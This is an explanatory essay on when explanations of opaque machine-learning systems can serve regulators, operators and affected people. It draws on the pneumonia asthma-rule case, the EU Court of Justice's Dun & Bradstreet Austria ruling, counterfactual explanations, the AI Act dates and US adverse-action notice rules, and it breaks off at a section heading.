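# What makes an explanation of an opaque machine-learning system usable by regulators and operators

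## Explanations, their users and the evidence behind them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a learned system produces its outputs. A learned system draws its rules from examples, unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that somebody wrote. Many learned systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot trace how an input leads to an output by reading the model, because it is too large, has a form nobody can read, or is secret.

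Hospitals, lenders and public authorities use machine-learning systems despite their opacity. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, or the person who works with its outputs. A validator is independent of the developers and checks the model before and during its use. The regulator is the public body that approves, supervises or sanctions that use, or the court that reviews it. An affected person is someone subject to a decision that the output informs. Any of them may receive an explanation and have to judge how far to rely on it. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough in form to serve as its own explanation. Other explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after the model has been trained.

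### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective Health Care project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, brought physicians and machine-learning researchers together to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. Each record included 46 findings from the time of admission, such as age and chest X-ray results, and whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11 per cent did. The researchers built their models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

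One of the eight methods was a rule learner. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give an example rule that predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later reported that on one of the project's datasets the program also produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld from asthmatics the care that had lowered their death rate.

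The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each finding a single weight. On the dataset of 14,199 patients the networks led by only about 0.02. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one visible weight that anybody could set to zero or make positive.

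The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma field. They rejected the networks because they could not find out which other patterns of the same kind a network contained. For example, pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would have recommended sending them home.

How much accuracy the team gave up depends on the measure. Cooper and colleagues found that all eight models were within one percentage point of each other on the clinically important error, the share of patients predicted to survive who died. In their paper, they list asthma only as a variable and object to neural networks in general terms, as hard to inspect and modify. The account of why the team rejected the networks therefore depends on the 2015 paper, whose lead author had worked on the original project.

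For that paper Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 records, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of death, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of findings. Every curve can go on a graph, and the contributions simply add up. A patient at the baseline has a total score of about −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk; one extra point takes that to about 23 per cent. The model reached an AUC of 0.8576, against 0.8432 for logistic regression and 0.8460 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and that people cannot read in the same way. On these data, then, readability cost nothing.

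The new model also contained the asthma pattern. It gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspect has the same cause. The American Association for the Advancement of Science abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the rule learner of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns at the time. Reading one model gives uncertain evidence about another. The researchers reason that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the shared data and did not observe it in a network.

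### Three questions about one rule

"Asthma lowers risk" can answer three different questions, and the answers differ.

One kind of statement describes which things occur together in the data. Among the recorded inpatients, asthma was associated with fewer deaths, and the rule is correct as a statement of that association. The evidence for it is observational, meaning a record of which inputs and outcomes (or, inside a model, which internal states) occur together.

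Another question is what changes the model's output. To find out, an analyst switches the asthma entry in a patient's record from no to yes, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. This gives interventional evidence, which comes from setting an input or an internal state to a chosen value and seeing what follows. In an additive model, the analyst can read the result from the asthma graph without running the model. For a neural network, the analyst has to do the experiment, but it takes little computation and puts no patient at risk.

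What would change the patient's outcome is a separate question. It concerns the effect of treating the patient at home or in hospital, and switching entries in a record cannot settle it. For example, Caruana and colleagues found that their model assigned lower risk to patients whose record had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function. A zero meant that the value was normal or that nobody had measured it. The likely reason for the lower risk is that physicians do not order the test for people who look healthy. Deleting a patient's test result would therefore improve the score without helping the patient.

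The project's own researchers warned of this problem in 1995. Their database held only inpatients, and Ambrosino and colleagues noted that any model built on it assumes that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not fare worse at home. That assumption fails for asthma. Cooper and colleagues stated the same assumption in 1997 and explained that nobody could test it directly, because a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would send some severely ill people home.

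They proposed instead to randomise clinicians to work with or without the decision aid, to see whether more patients could stay at home without worse outcomes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that such a trial can establish a benefit without a complete explanation of the model. The result holds for the combination of model, clinicians and working routine tested, and it does not show that the model's reasons are sound. A regulator with a good trial may therefore need less from an explanation. The pneumonia team had no trial yet and was deciding whether a model was safe enough to enter one.

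*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) formalises the distinction between watching and changing by sorting evidence about models into three levels, from lowest to highest: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Counterfactual evidence concerns what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Methods for interpreting models usually provide evidence from the lower two levels, but the conclusions people draw from them often require the highest.

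### Forms of explanation and what their users decide

The asthma rule was part of a model that people could read. Explanations of opaque systems take other forms:

- A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, for example how far age and fever each pushed a patient's score up. There are competing formulas for dividing the credit; SHAP, a widely used method, is based on one of them.
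- A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output: with a lower respiration rate, the model would have classed this patient as low risk.
- A simplified surrogate is a small readable model that somebody fits to the outputs of the opaque one. LIME, another common method, does this in the neighbourhood of a single case.
- A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output.
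- An account of internal components describes which parts of a network carry out a behaviour, and how. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and call the parts responsible for one behaviour a circuit.
- A system's own stated reasons are text that the system writes about its answer. In language models this includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer.

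People use these explanations to make different decisions. An affected person has to choose whether to accept a decision, contest it, or change something and apply again. To choose, they need an explanation of which grounds counted in their own case, in a form they can check and dispute. Correcting the record may not be enough. Mukundan and colleagues describe a job applicant who agrees that a company has her employment history right but objects to the company treating it as a sign of poor integrity. In their view, the burden then lies with the institution, since nobody can be expected to disprove a claim about a hidden trait.

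An operator at the bedside must decide immediately whether to follow one score for one patient. It helps to know when the score deserves less trust than usual, and the explanation has to fit into the time available. The hospital, which operates the whole system, decides whether to keep running it.

Validators examine the model across its entire intended range to determine whether it does what its developers claim and where it fails. They need enough detail to repeat the analysis themselves, and can handle far more complexity than a patient or a ward physician. A regulator decides whether to approve, release, restrict or withdraw a system, or let it keep running, and may later have to defend that decision in court. Mukundan and colleagues argue that access to source code, parameters or feature attributions is not sufficient for this purpose. Such material helps to show how a system produced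 an output, but doesn't establish what the output entitles anyone to conclude about a person.

A model can be fit for one decision but not another. In lecture slides on the pneumonia data, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they actually receive, and the asthma pattern is useful for that forecast.

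### Seven candidate requirements

An explanation plausibly needs seven properties before someone can base a decision on it. Whether every decision requires all seven is an open question, and the pneumonia project met some more fully than others.

| Requirement | What it demands | In the pneumonia project |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation describes what the model actually computes, as opposed to what sounds plausible | The rule was part of the rule learner's model; for the neural networks it was a conjecture |
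| Stability | The explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed | Caruana and colleagues trained on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew the spread on each graph |
| Reproducibility | A second competent analyst reaches a compatible explanation of the same system | The asthma pattern came back in 2015, though in a new model of the old data |
| Interventional support | Somebody changed an input or internal state and saw the effect that the explanation predicts | Easy to obtain for the models, unethical to obtain for the patients |
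| Stated scope | The explanation names the population, use and version of the system for which it holds | The authors stated that the data covered inpatients only |
| Intelligibility to the user | The person who decides can understand the explanation correctly | Single rules were easy to read; the sets that Cooper and colleagues tested held between 90 and 427 of them |
| Bearing on the decision | The explanation concerns something on which the decision turns | The rule affected which model the team was willing to try on patients |

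Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is to the model and how easily people can understand it. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description, which no one can take in, and every simplification leaves something out. They cite a proposal by the philosopher Anders Søgaard to choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its mismatch with the model. The weights depend on the user. Somebody debugging a model should accept a long explanation for the sake of accuracy, while a user deciding whether to trust one prediction is generally better off with a short one. A validator and a patient may therefore need different explanations of the same output.

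It also matters whether an explanation can be proved wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that heat maps and pictures of network components often serve as aids to intuition, with no claim that evidence could refute. For example, the statement that a model "attends to the lung" is hard to disprove, but a validator can test in an afternoon the prediction that covering the lung will change the diagnosis.

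### Nobody holds the correct explanation

A prediction that a patient will die can be checked against what happens, but there is no comparable outcome for checking an explanation of an opaque model. Checking it would require a correct account of what the network computes, and anyone who had that account would not need an explanation method. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. They argue that published benchmarks often do not solve it, because developers tend to formally define the property their own method was optimised for and then score rival methods by that standard, although the rivals may serve quite different purposes. There are exceptions, such as artificial test cases in which the experimenters know the right answer in advance, but a good result on those still has to carry over to the system the regulator is assessing.

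Schuster and Boge propose consistency as a partial substitute, in the form of two criteria.

Explanation method robustness applies to a single method. Similar cases should receive similar explanations, and clearly different cases should receive different ones. Write z for a case (an input together with the model's output) and X(z) for the explanation that the method gives. With d′ as a measure of distance between cases and d as a measure of distance between explanations, the criterion reads

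if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

The same two conditions apply to whole models. A method should give similar explanations for two similarly trained networks and different explanations for two very different ones. Because distinct cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, a weaker version of the second condition requires only that they be unlikely to receive the same one.

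Explanatory robustness applies across methods. Methods with the same goal should agree, within a tolerance, about the same case or model, and should not agree when applied to different cases or models. The paper calls for each method to pass on its own before being compared with others.

Both halves of each criterion are necessary. A method that returned the same explanation for every patient would fully satisfy the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. Applying both halves only to individual cases is still not enough. A method that copied out the patient's record and the score would give similar answers for similar cases and different answers for different ones without examining the model. The requirement that different models get different explanations would catch this. A validator who tests an explanation tool only by varying the inputs therefore omits the most informative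 check, which is to vary the model.

Existing explanation tools perform poorly on consistency. Schuster and Boge cite work in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed, and a comparison of many methods in which none fully met the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations.

Passing would not settle the matter either, because methods can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake. The pneumonia project illustrates this with models rather than explanation methods. A rule learner, a logistic regression and an additive model built twenty years later all assigned lower risk to asthmatics. Anyone who took their agreement as evidence about treatment would have been misled, because all three models relied on the same hospital records. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point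 about measurement, where several indicators may agree because they share one institution's bias.

Schuster and Boge present their work as purely conceptual. The studies they cite show that failing the criteria damages trust in an explanation, but they leave it to later research to determine how closely passing them is associated with being correct. For now, failing the criteria gives a validator good reason to reject a method, but passing them is only weak evidence for accepting it. The tolerances are a matter of convention, so a regulator who wrote such a test into a rule would have to decide how much similarity to require.

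### Explanations that fit the evidence equally well

More data often cannot make up for the missing ground truth, as some invented figures for the asthma case show. Suppose that 8 per cent of the asthmatic inpatients died and 11 per cent of the others. Perhaps asthma protects people and lowers the risk by three percentage points wherever they are treated. Or perhaps 12 per cent of non-asthmatics die under ordinary care, asthma adds five points, intensive care removes ten, and nine in ten asthmatics receive intensive care against one in ten of the rest. That gives the same death rates, 12 + 5 − 9 = 8 per cent for asthmatics and 12 − 1 = 11 per cent for the others. But without intensive care, 8 per cent of asthmatics would die in the first case and 17 per cent in the second.

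A standard formula, which Mukundan and colleagues set out, describes what happened to the coefficient. When an analysis leaves out a relevant variable X₂, the slope b₁ that it finds for X₁ differs from the slope β₁ in the fuller model by

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here X₁ is asthma, X₂ is intensive care and β₂ is the effect of intensive care. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the fraction is the difference in how often the two groups receive intensive care, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The fitted slope is 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.8 = −0.03, so asthma, which raises risk, appears to lower it. The 46 findings in the pneumonia records came from admission and did not include later treatment, so no method working on those findings could have made the correction.

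Mukundan and colleagues give the argument in general form. Let o stand for everything on record and z for a hidden cause or trait. Any account of how the hidden thing relates to the record, q(z | o), combines with the observed distribution p(o) into

p_q(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

Summing over z gives back p(o), whatever q was, so every such account fits the record perfectly, and there are infinitely many of them unless something restricts q. Statisticians say that the explanation is not identifiable. A million more records of the same kind would pin down p(o) more precisely but would not narrow the choice of q. The prediction can still be excellent, so accuracy on recorded outcomes cannot establish that an explanation of what lies behind them is correct. That requires a different kind of evidence or an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend, such as the physicians' knowledge that asthma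 is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia.

Explanations of the model itself face a version of the same problem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) identifies as the common root of many failures in interpretability research. Analysts have one advantage here, because they can intervene on a model as often as they like. Each well-chosen intervention rules out some candidate explanations, but several may remain, as happens with circuits. The number remaining depends on which experiments the analysts run and how flexible they allow the explanations to be. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations, whereas current methods tend to return one arbitrarily.

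A decision does not always require settling on a single explanation. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified under every explanation that the evidence leaves open. Even the accepted explanation of the asthma result involves more than one factor. Slides by Caruana (2017) mention that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner, and the admission records cannot separate the effect of early arrival from that of intensive treatment. Physicians can keep asthmatics in hospital without separating the two, but to send the milder cases home they would need to, and that would require data on patients treated at home.

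## A refused phone contract: what the EU Court of Justice requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments and had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria how it had reached that result. Her request led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the ruling of 27 February in which the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what an organisation must tell a person about an automated decision.

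### From Vienna to Luxembourg

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It refers to Article 22, which generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22(3) lets the person demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

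Dun & Bradstreet had supplied the score, while the operator had refused the contract. An earlier ruling, from December 2023 on the German credit agency SCHUFA, covers cases where one firm produces the score and another makes the decision. Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that an outside agency's score falls under Article 22 if the firm that buys it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

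The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK the information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more than it already had. It had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at a forecast of her behaviour. The decision became final, but the company added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that it had done enough. CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court now had to specify what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, whose minimum list had four items:

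- the personal data about CK that went into the factors of the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as in an age band

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With it, CK could have checked the answer by seeing whether the stated rule fitted other people's results.

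There was good reason to check because, according to the Vienna court, the score that the company had sent CK indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment actually used treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the score would not have helped her understand that assessment. The expert's list also suggests that the method may have been little more than a table of points. If so, CK could not follow it mainly because it was secret, rather than because it was complex.

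### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much information is enough. The judges reasoned that the right to this information exists mainly so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. They therefore held that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

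Before the ruling, according to Górski, scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gave people a full right to explanation or only a limited right to be informed. National courts often asked for little detail. An appeal court in Amsterdam, for example, required disclosure only of the weights that factors carry across all cases, which may not reveal what decided a particular case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU right "now has content".

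The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result, however complex the operations are. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough. Most people cannot work out from a formula why they were refused, and a full account of the computation is too long for them to find the reasons in it. The formula may still be useful to someone checking the explanation. The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item.

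The word "actually" bears on the mismatch between the two results. If Dun & Bradstreet merely failed to send CK the assessment it gave the operator, she can obtain it under her general right of access, because a credit profile is personal data. If the company calculated the two results differently, it must explain the difference. The ruling thus requires a faithful explanation, one that describes the calculation the company actually used. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself, but the Court of Justice's answer does not require that much.

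Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person receives. That person must receive at least some information. The authority or court must also weigh the interests case by case, so the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a secret. An authority or court could therefore read the formula and compare it with the explanation, while CK receives a short account in plain language. However, the ruling requires this disclosure so that the authority or court can balance the interests, and it doesn't prescribe a test of whether the explanation is true.

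The Court also accepted that a simpler kind of information might be enough, but did not require it. It left the decision to the court in Vienna, holding that for profiling like CK's, that court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says that this "could in particular be appropriate".

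### Counterfactual explanations

A statement of this kind is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the idea prominent in a 2017 paper written with the GDPR in mind. In their definition, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, restate it, a counterfactual is the input closest to the person's own that falls on the other side of the decision boundary. Write x for the person's data, x′ for an alternative, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance. The task is then to

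minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

A computer can search for the answer by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises alternatives whose output misses the target, and the distance term penalises large changes to the data. The search raises λ until the output is as close to the target as the user wants.

Finding a counterfactual requires only the ability to run the model on altered data. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) list this as an advantage of the method, along with its low cost and how easily people understand the result. A company can also report a counterfactual without publishing its formula. The evidence is interventional, and if the search runs on the model that made the decision, the counterfactual is true of that model.

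Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by entering the altered data and seeing whether the decision changes. Counterfactuals therefore avoid an objection made to LIME and SHAP explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that a person who challenges one of those explanations is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself.

### Several true answers to one refusal

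Suppose that a lender uses the rule

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

with income in units of 10,000 euros, and accepts anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, so the lender refuses. All of the following alternatives would have led to acceptance:

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros | 1 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
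| 30,000 euros | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| 25,000 euros | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 55,000 euros | 2 | 11 − 6 = 5 |

Which alternative is closest depends on the units, even when the lender's rule and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the distance is the sum of the changes in the two entries. With income in units of 10,000 euros, the first two rows tie at a distance of 1. With income in thousands, the first row is 10 away and the second is still 1 away, so the program reports the missed payment. With income in units of 100,000 euros, the first row is 0.1 away, so the program reports income. Developers can rescale each entry by how much it varies among applicants, but then they must choose which applicants to include. They must also tell the program which values are possible. Otherwise it may report that the applicant would have succeeded with one third of a missed payment, which gives a score of exactly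 5.

The most useful row depends on what the applicant wants to do. If she plans to apply again, she needs to know about income, since she cannot undo a past missed payment. If the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, she needs the second row. Huang and Grote call the first purpose recourse, which aims to change a future decision, and the second contestability, which aims to reverse a past one. One counterfactual will rarely serve both, because recourse requires things a person can change, while a challenge often rests on characteristics she cannot easily change, such as race or age.

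Even advice for a new application can mislead. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and colleagues, who point out that counterfactuals often ignore how one feature affects another, as income affects savings. A list of altered entries shows the applicant the values she would need to reach, but it may not show her what to do to reach them or whether she can.

The lender chooses what to report, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. If it mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she may never learn of the false entry. Huang and Grote call this selective reporting "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. The Court of Justice's ruling gives her some protection against it. A notice that mentioned only income would hardly let her understand which of her data the lender had used, and her right of access also lets her see the record itself.

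Discrimination makes the choice harder. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second fact even if the first counts as the smaller change. Finding such facts can take many searches, because a model may treat an applicant differently only if she were both white and a man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of changes to try.

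### The AI Act and its new dates

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit assessment.

Articles 13 and 14 mainly benefit operators. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions and make a high-risk system transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Górski leaves both articles out of his study of consumers because they govern the relationship between developer and operator.

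Article 86 entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the operator. The operator must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can cover a case in which a clerk decides after looking at a score.

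Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski argues that credit assessment therefore falls under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive instead. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, that provision entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing.

The EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July and moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, are postponed to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

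| Provision | Who owes what to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation responsible for an automated decision owes the affected person an explanation and a way to contest it | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender owes the consumer an explanation of the assessment | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer owes the operator a system whose output it can interpret | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
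| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer and operator must make effective human oversight possible | The same two dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The operator owes the affected person an explanation of the system's role and the decision | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply, because it is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk obligations. The original timetable applied it from 2 August 2026. But it covers only Annex III systems, and Cuatrecasas gives 2 December 2027 as the application date for those systems. If their high-risk classification takes effect only then, nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before that date.

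### Lawful explanations of wrong decisions

Górski calls explanations that comply on paper without helping anyone a "regulatory fiction". He argues that explanation methods grew out of developers' need to improve their models. In earlier work that he cites, lawyers who saw passages of text with the most influential words marked were unsure what to make of them. Judges are not expected to explain their rulings by describing the activity of their neurons, and a description of a model's internal workings should not be enough for a customer either. Górski would require a justification that connects the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual rules through an argument the customer can challenge.

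*The explanation dialogues* (2025) provides some support for this. Researchers showed technical explanations to legal scholars, but could not declare any of the methods compliant with the GDPR. Whether the scholars saw an explanation as compliant depended closely on whether it let people exercise their rights.

However, a justification can be untrue even if it is persuasive or, like "equal weighting", in plain language. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft justifications, but warns that they may invent facts. The ruling requires the company to explain why it actually refused CK, which a good argument for refusing her would not have shown. But a faithful explanation does not mean that the model is fair. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a discriminatory model, where an explanation that correctly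 shows the bias is still faithful.

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would show that a lender's decision was wrong by the lender's own standards. By the stricter standard, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. By the weaker one, it is wrong if people with the applicant's true data repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold, but the lender refuses her because its model or its record of her is inaccurate.

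They prove that a counterfactual establishes neither. In the lending example, an applicant with one missed payment and an income of 39,000 euros scores 4.8 and fails, while another with 40,000 euros scores 5 and passes. If two people this similar should receive the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the acceptance. Sometimes neither decision is a mistake, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old who cannot legally sign. The paper reaches a similar result for LIME. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd, this shows at most that the model's estimates are wrong for someone like her.

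Other kinds of evidence can show more. One is an error in the record that changes the outcome when corrected. To find such an error, applicants need to see their data and try alternatives on the model. Another is information the model did not use, such as the drafts a student presents to answer an accusation of cheating.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose that a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. If the lender has no reason to prefer the one it uses, the chance that this model is wrong about her is therefore at least

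min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

The calculation assumes that her data are correct. It also gives only a lower limit, so unanimous models would not prove the refusal right.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence. They acknowledge that lenders would have to train extra models, might expose trade secrets and would spend time on every new document. But they reply that the right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a firm unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The Luxembourg court did not go nearly that far. Its judgment mentions the effect of different personal data, but not what other models would have decided.

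Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they set a lower standard for the information needed to contest a decision. It only has to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review. They also accept grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out. For example, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can justify a challenge without any evidence about how well the applicant would have done the job. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues consider what should overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote consider what should reopen it. Both papers treat counterfactuals as a poor tool for finding errors in the record. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage because it has the applicant's debts wrong. The bank could have found the error more easily by showing her the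 record and asking whether it was correct.

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. This proposal would be expensive, and some critics of the right to explanation would rather have independent institutions test whole models for safety, as happens with medicines. Huang and Grote reply that such testing gives individuals no way to object for themselves.

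Questions of this kind help only if they are about the model that made the decision. CK already had very good credit according to the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her, so no change to her data could have turned that result into an acceptance. Somebody would have to see both calculations to find out why the operator had received a different score. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court.

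## Reasons for a refused loan: two ways of crediting a feature

Refused borrowers in the United States have a right to reasons that is older than the GDPR and requires less of the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that rejects an application to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons for the decision. Lawyers call the lender's letter an adverse-action notice.

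When a lender uses an opaque model to refuse a loan, it has to work out which of the model's many inputs, or features, were the reasons. The best-known method for this is the Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP. It has two versions, which can produce different reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB warns that more than four are unlikely to help. Under the regulation, it is also not enough to say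 that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes this rule.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor affected the decision. The notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The law requires only that the notice name the right factors, so an American notice can be little more than a list of them.

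Many lenders combine a model's score with a loan officer's judgment. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the model passes an applicant and the officer refuses her, she must receive the officer's reasons, even if the model scored the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer.

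Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries were one of them). According to the CFPB, disclosing these factors does not replace giving the reasons that ECOA requires. This distinction would have helped CK in Vienna, whose score did not match the refusal.

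### Two circulars and their withdrawal

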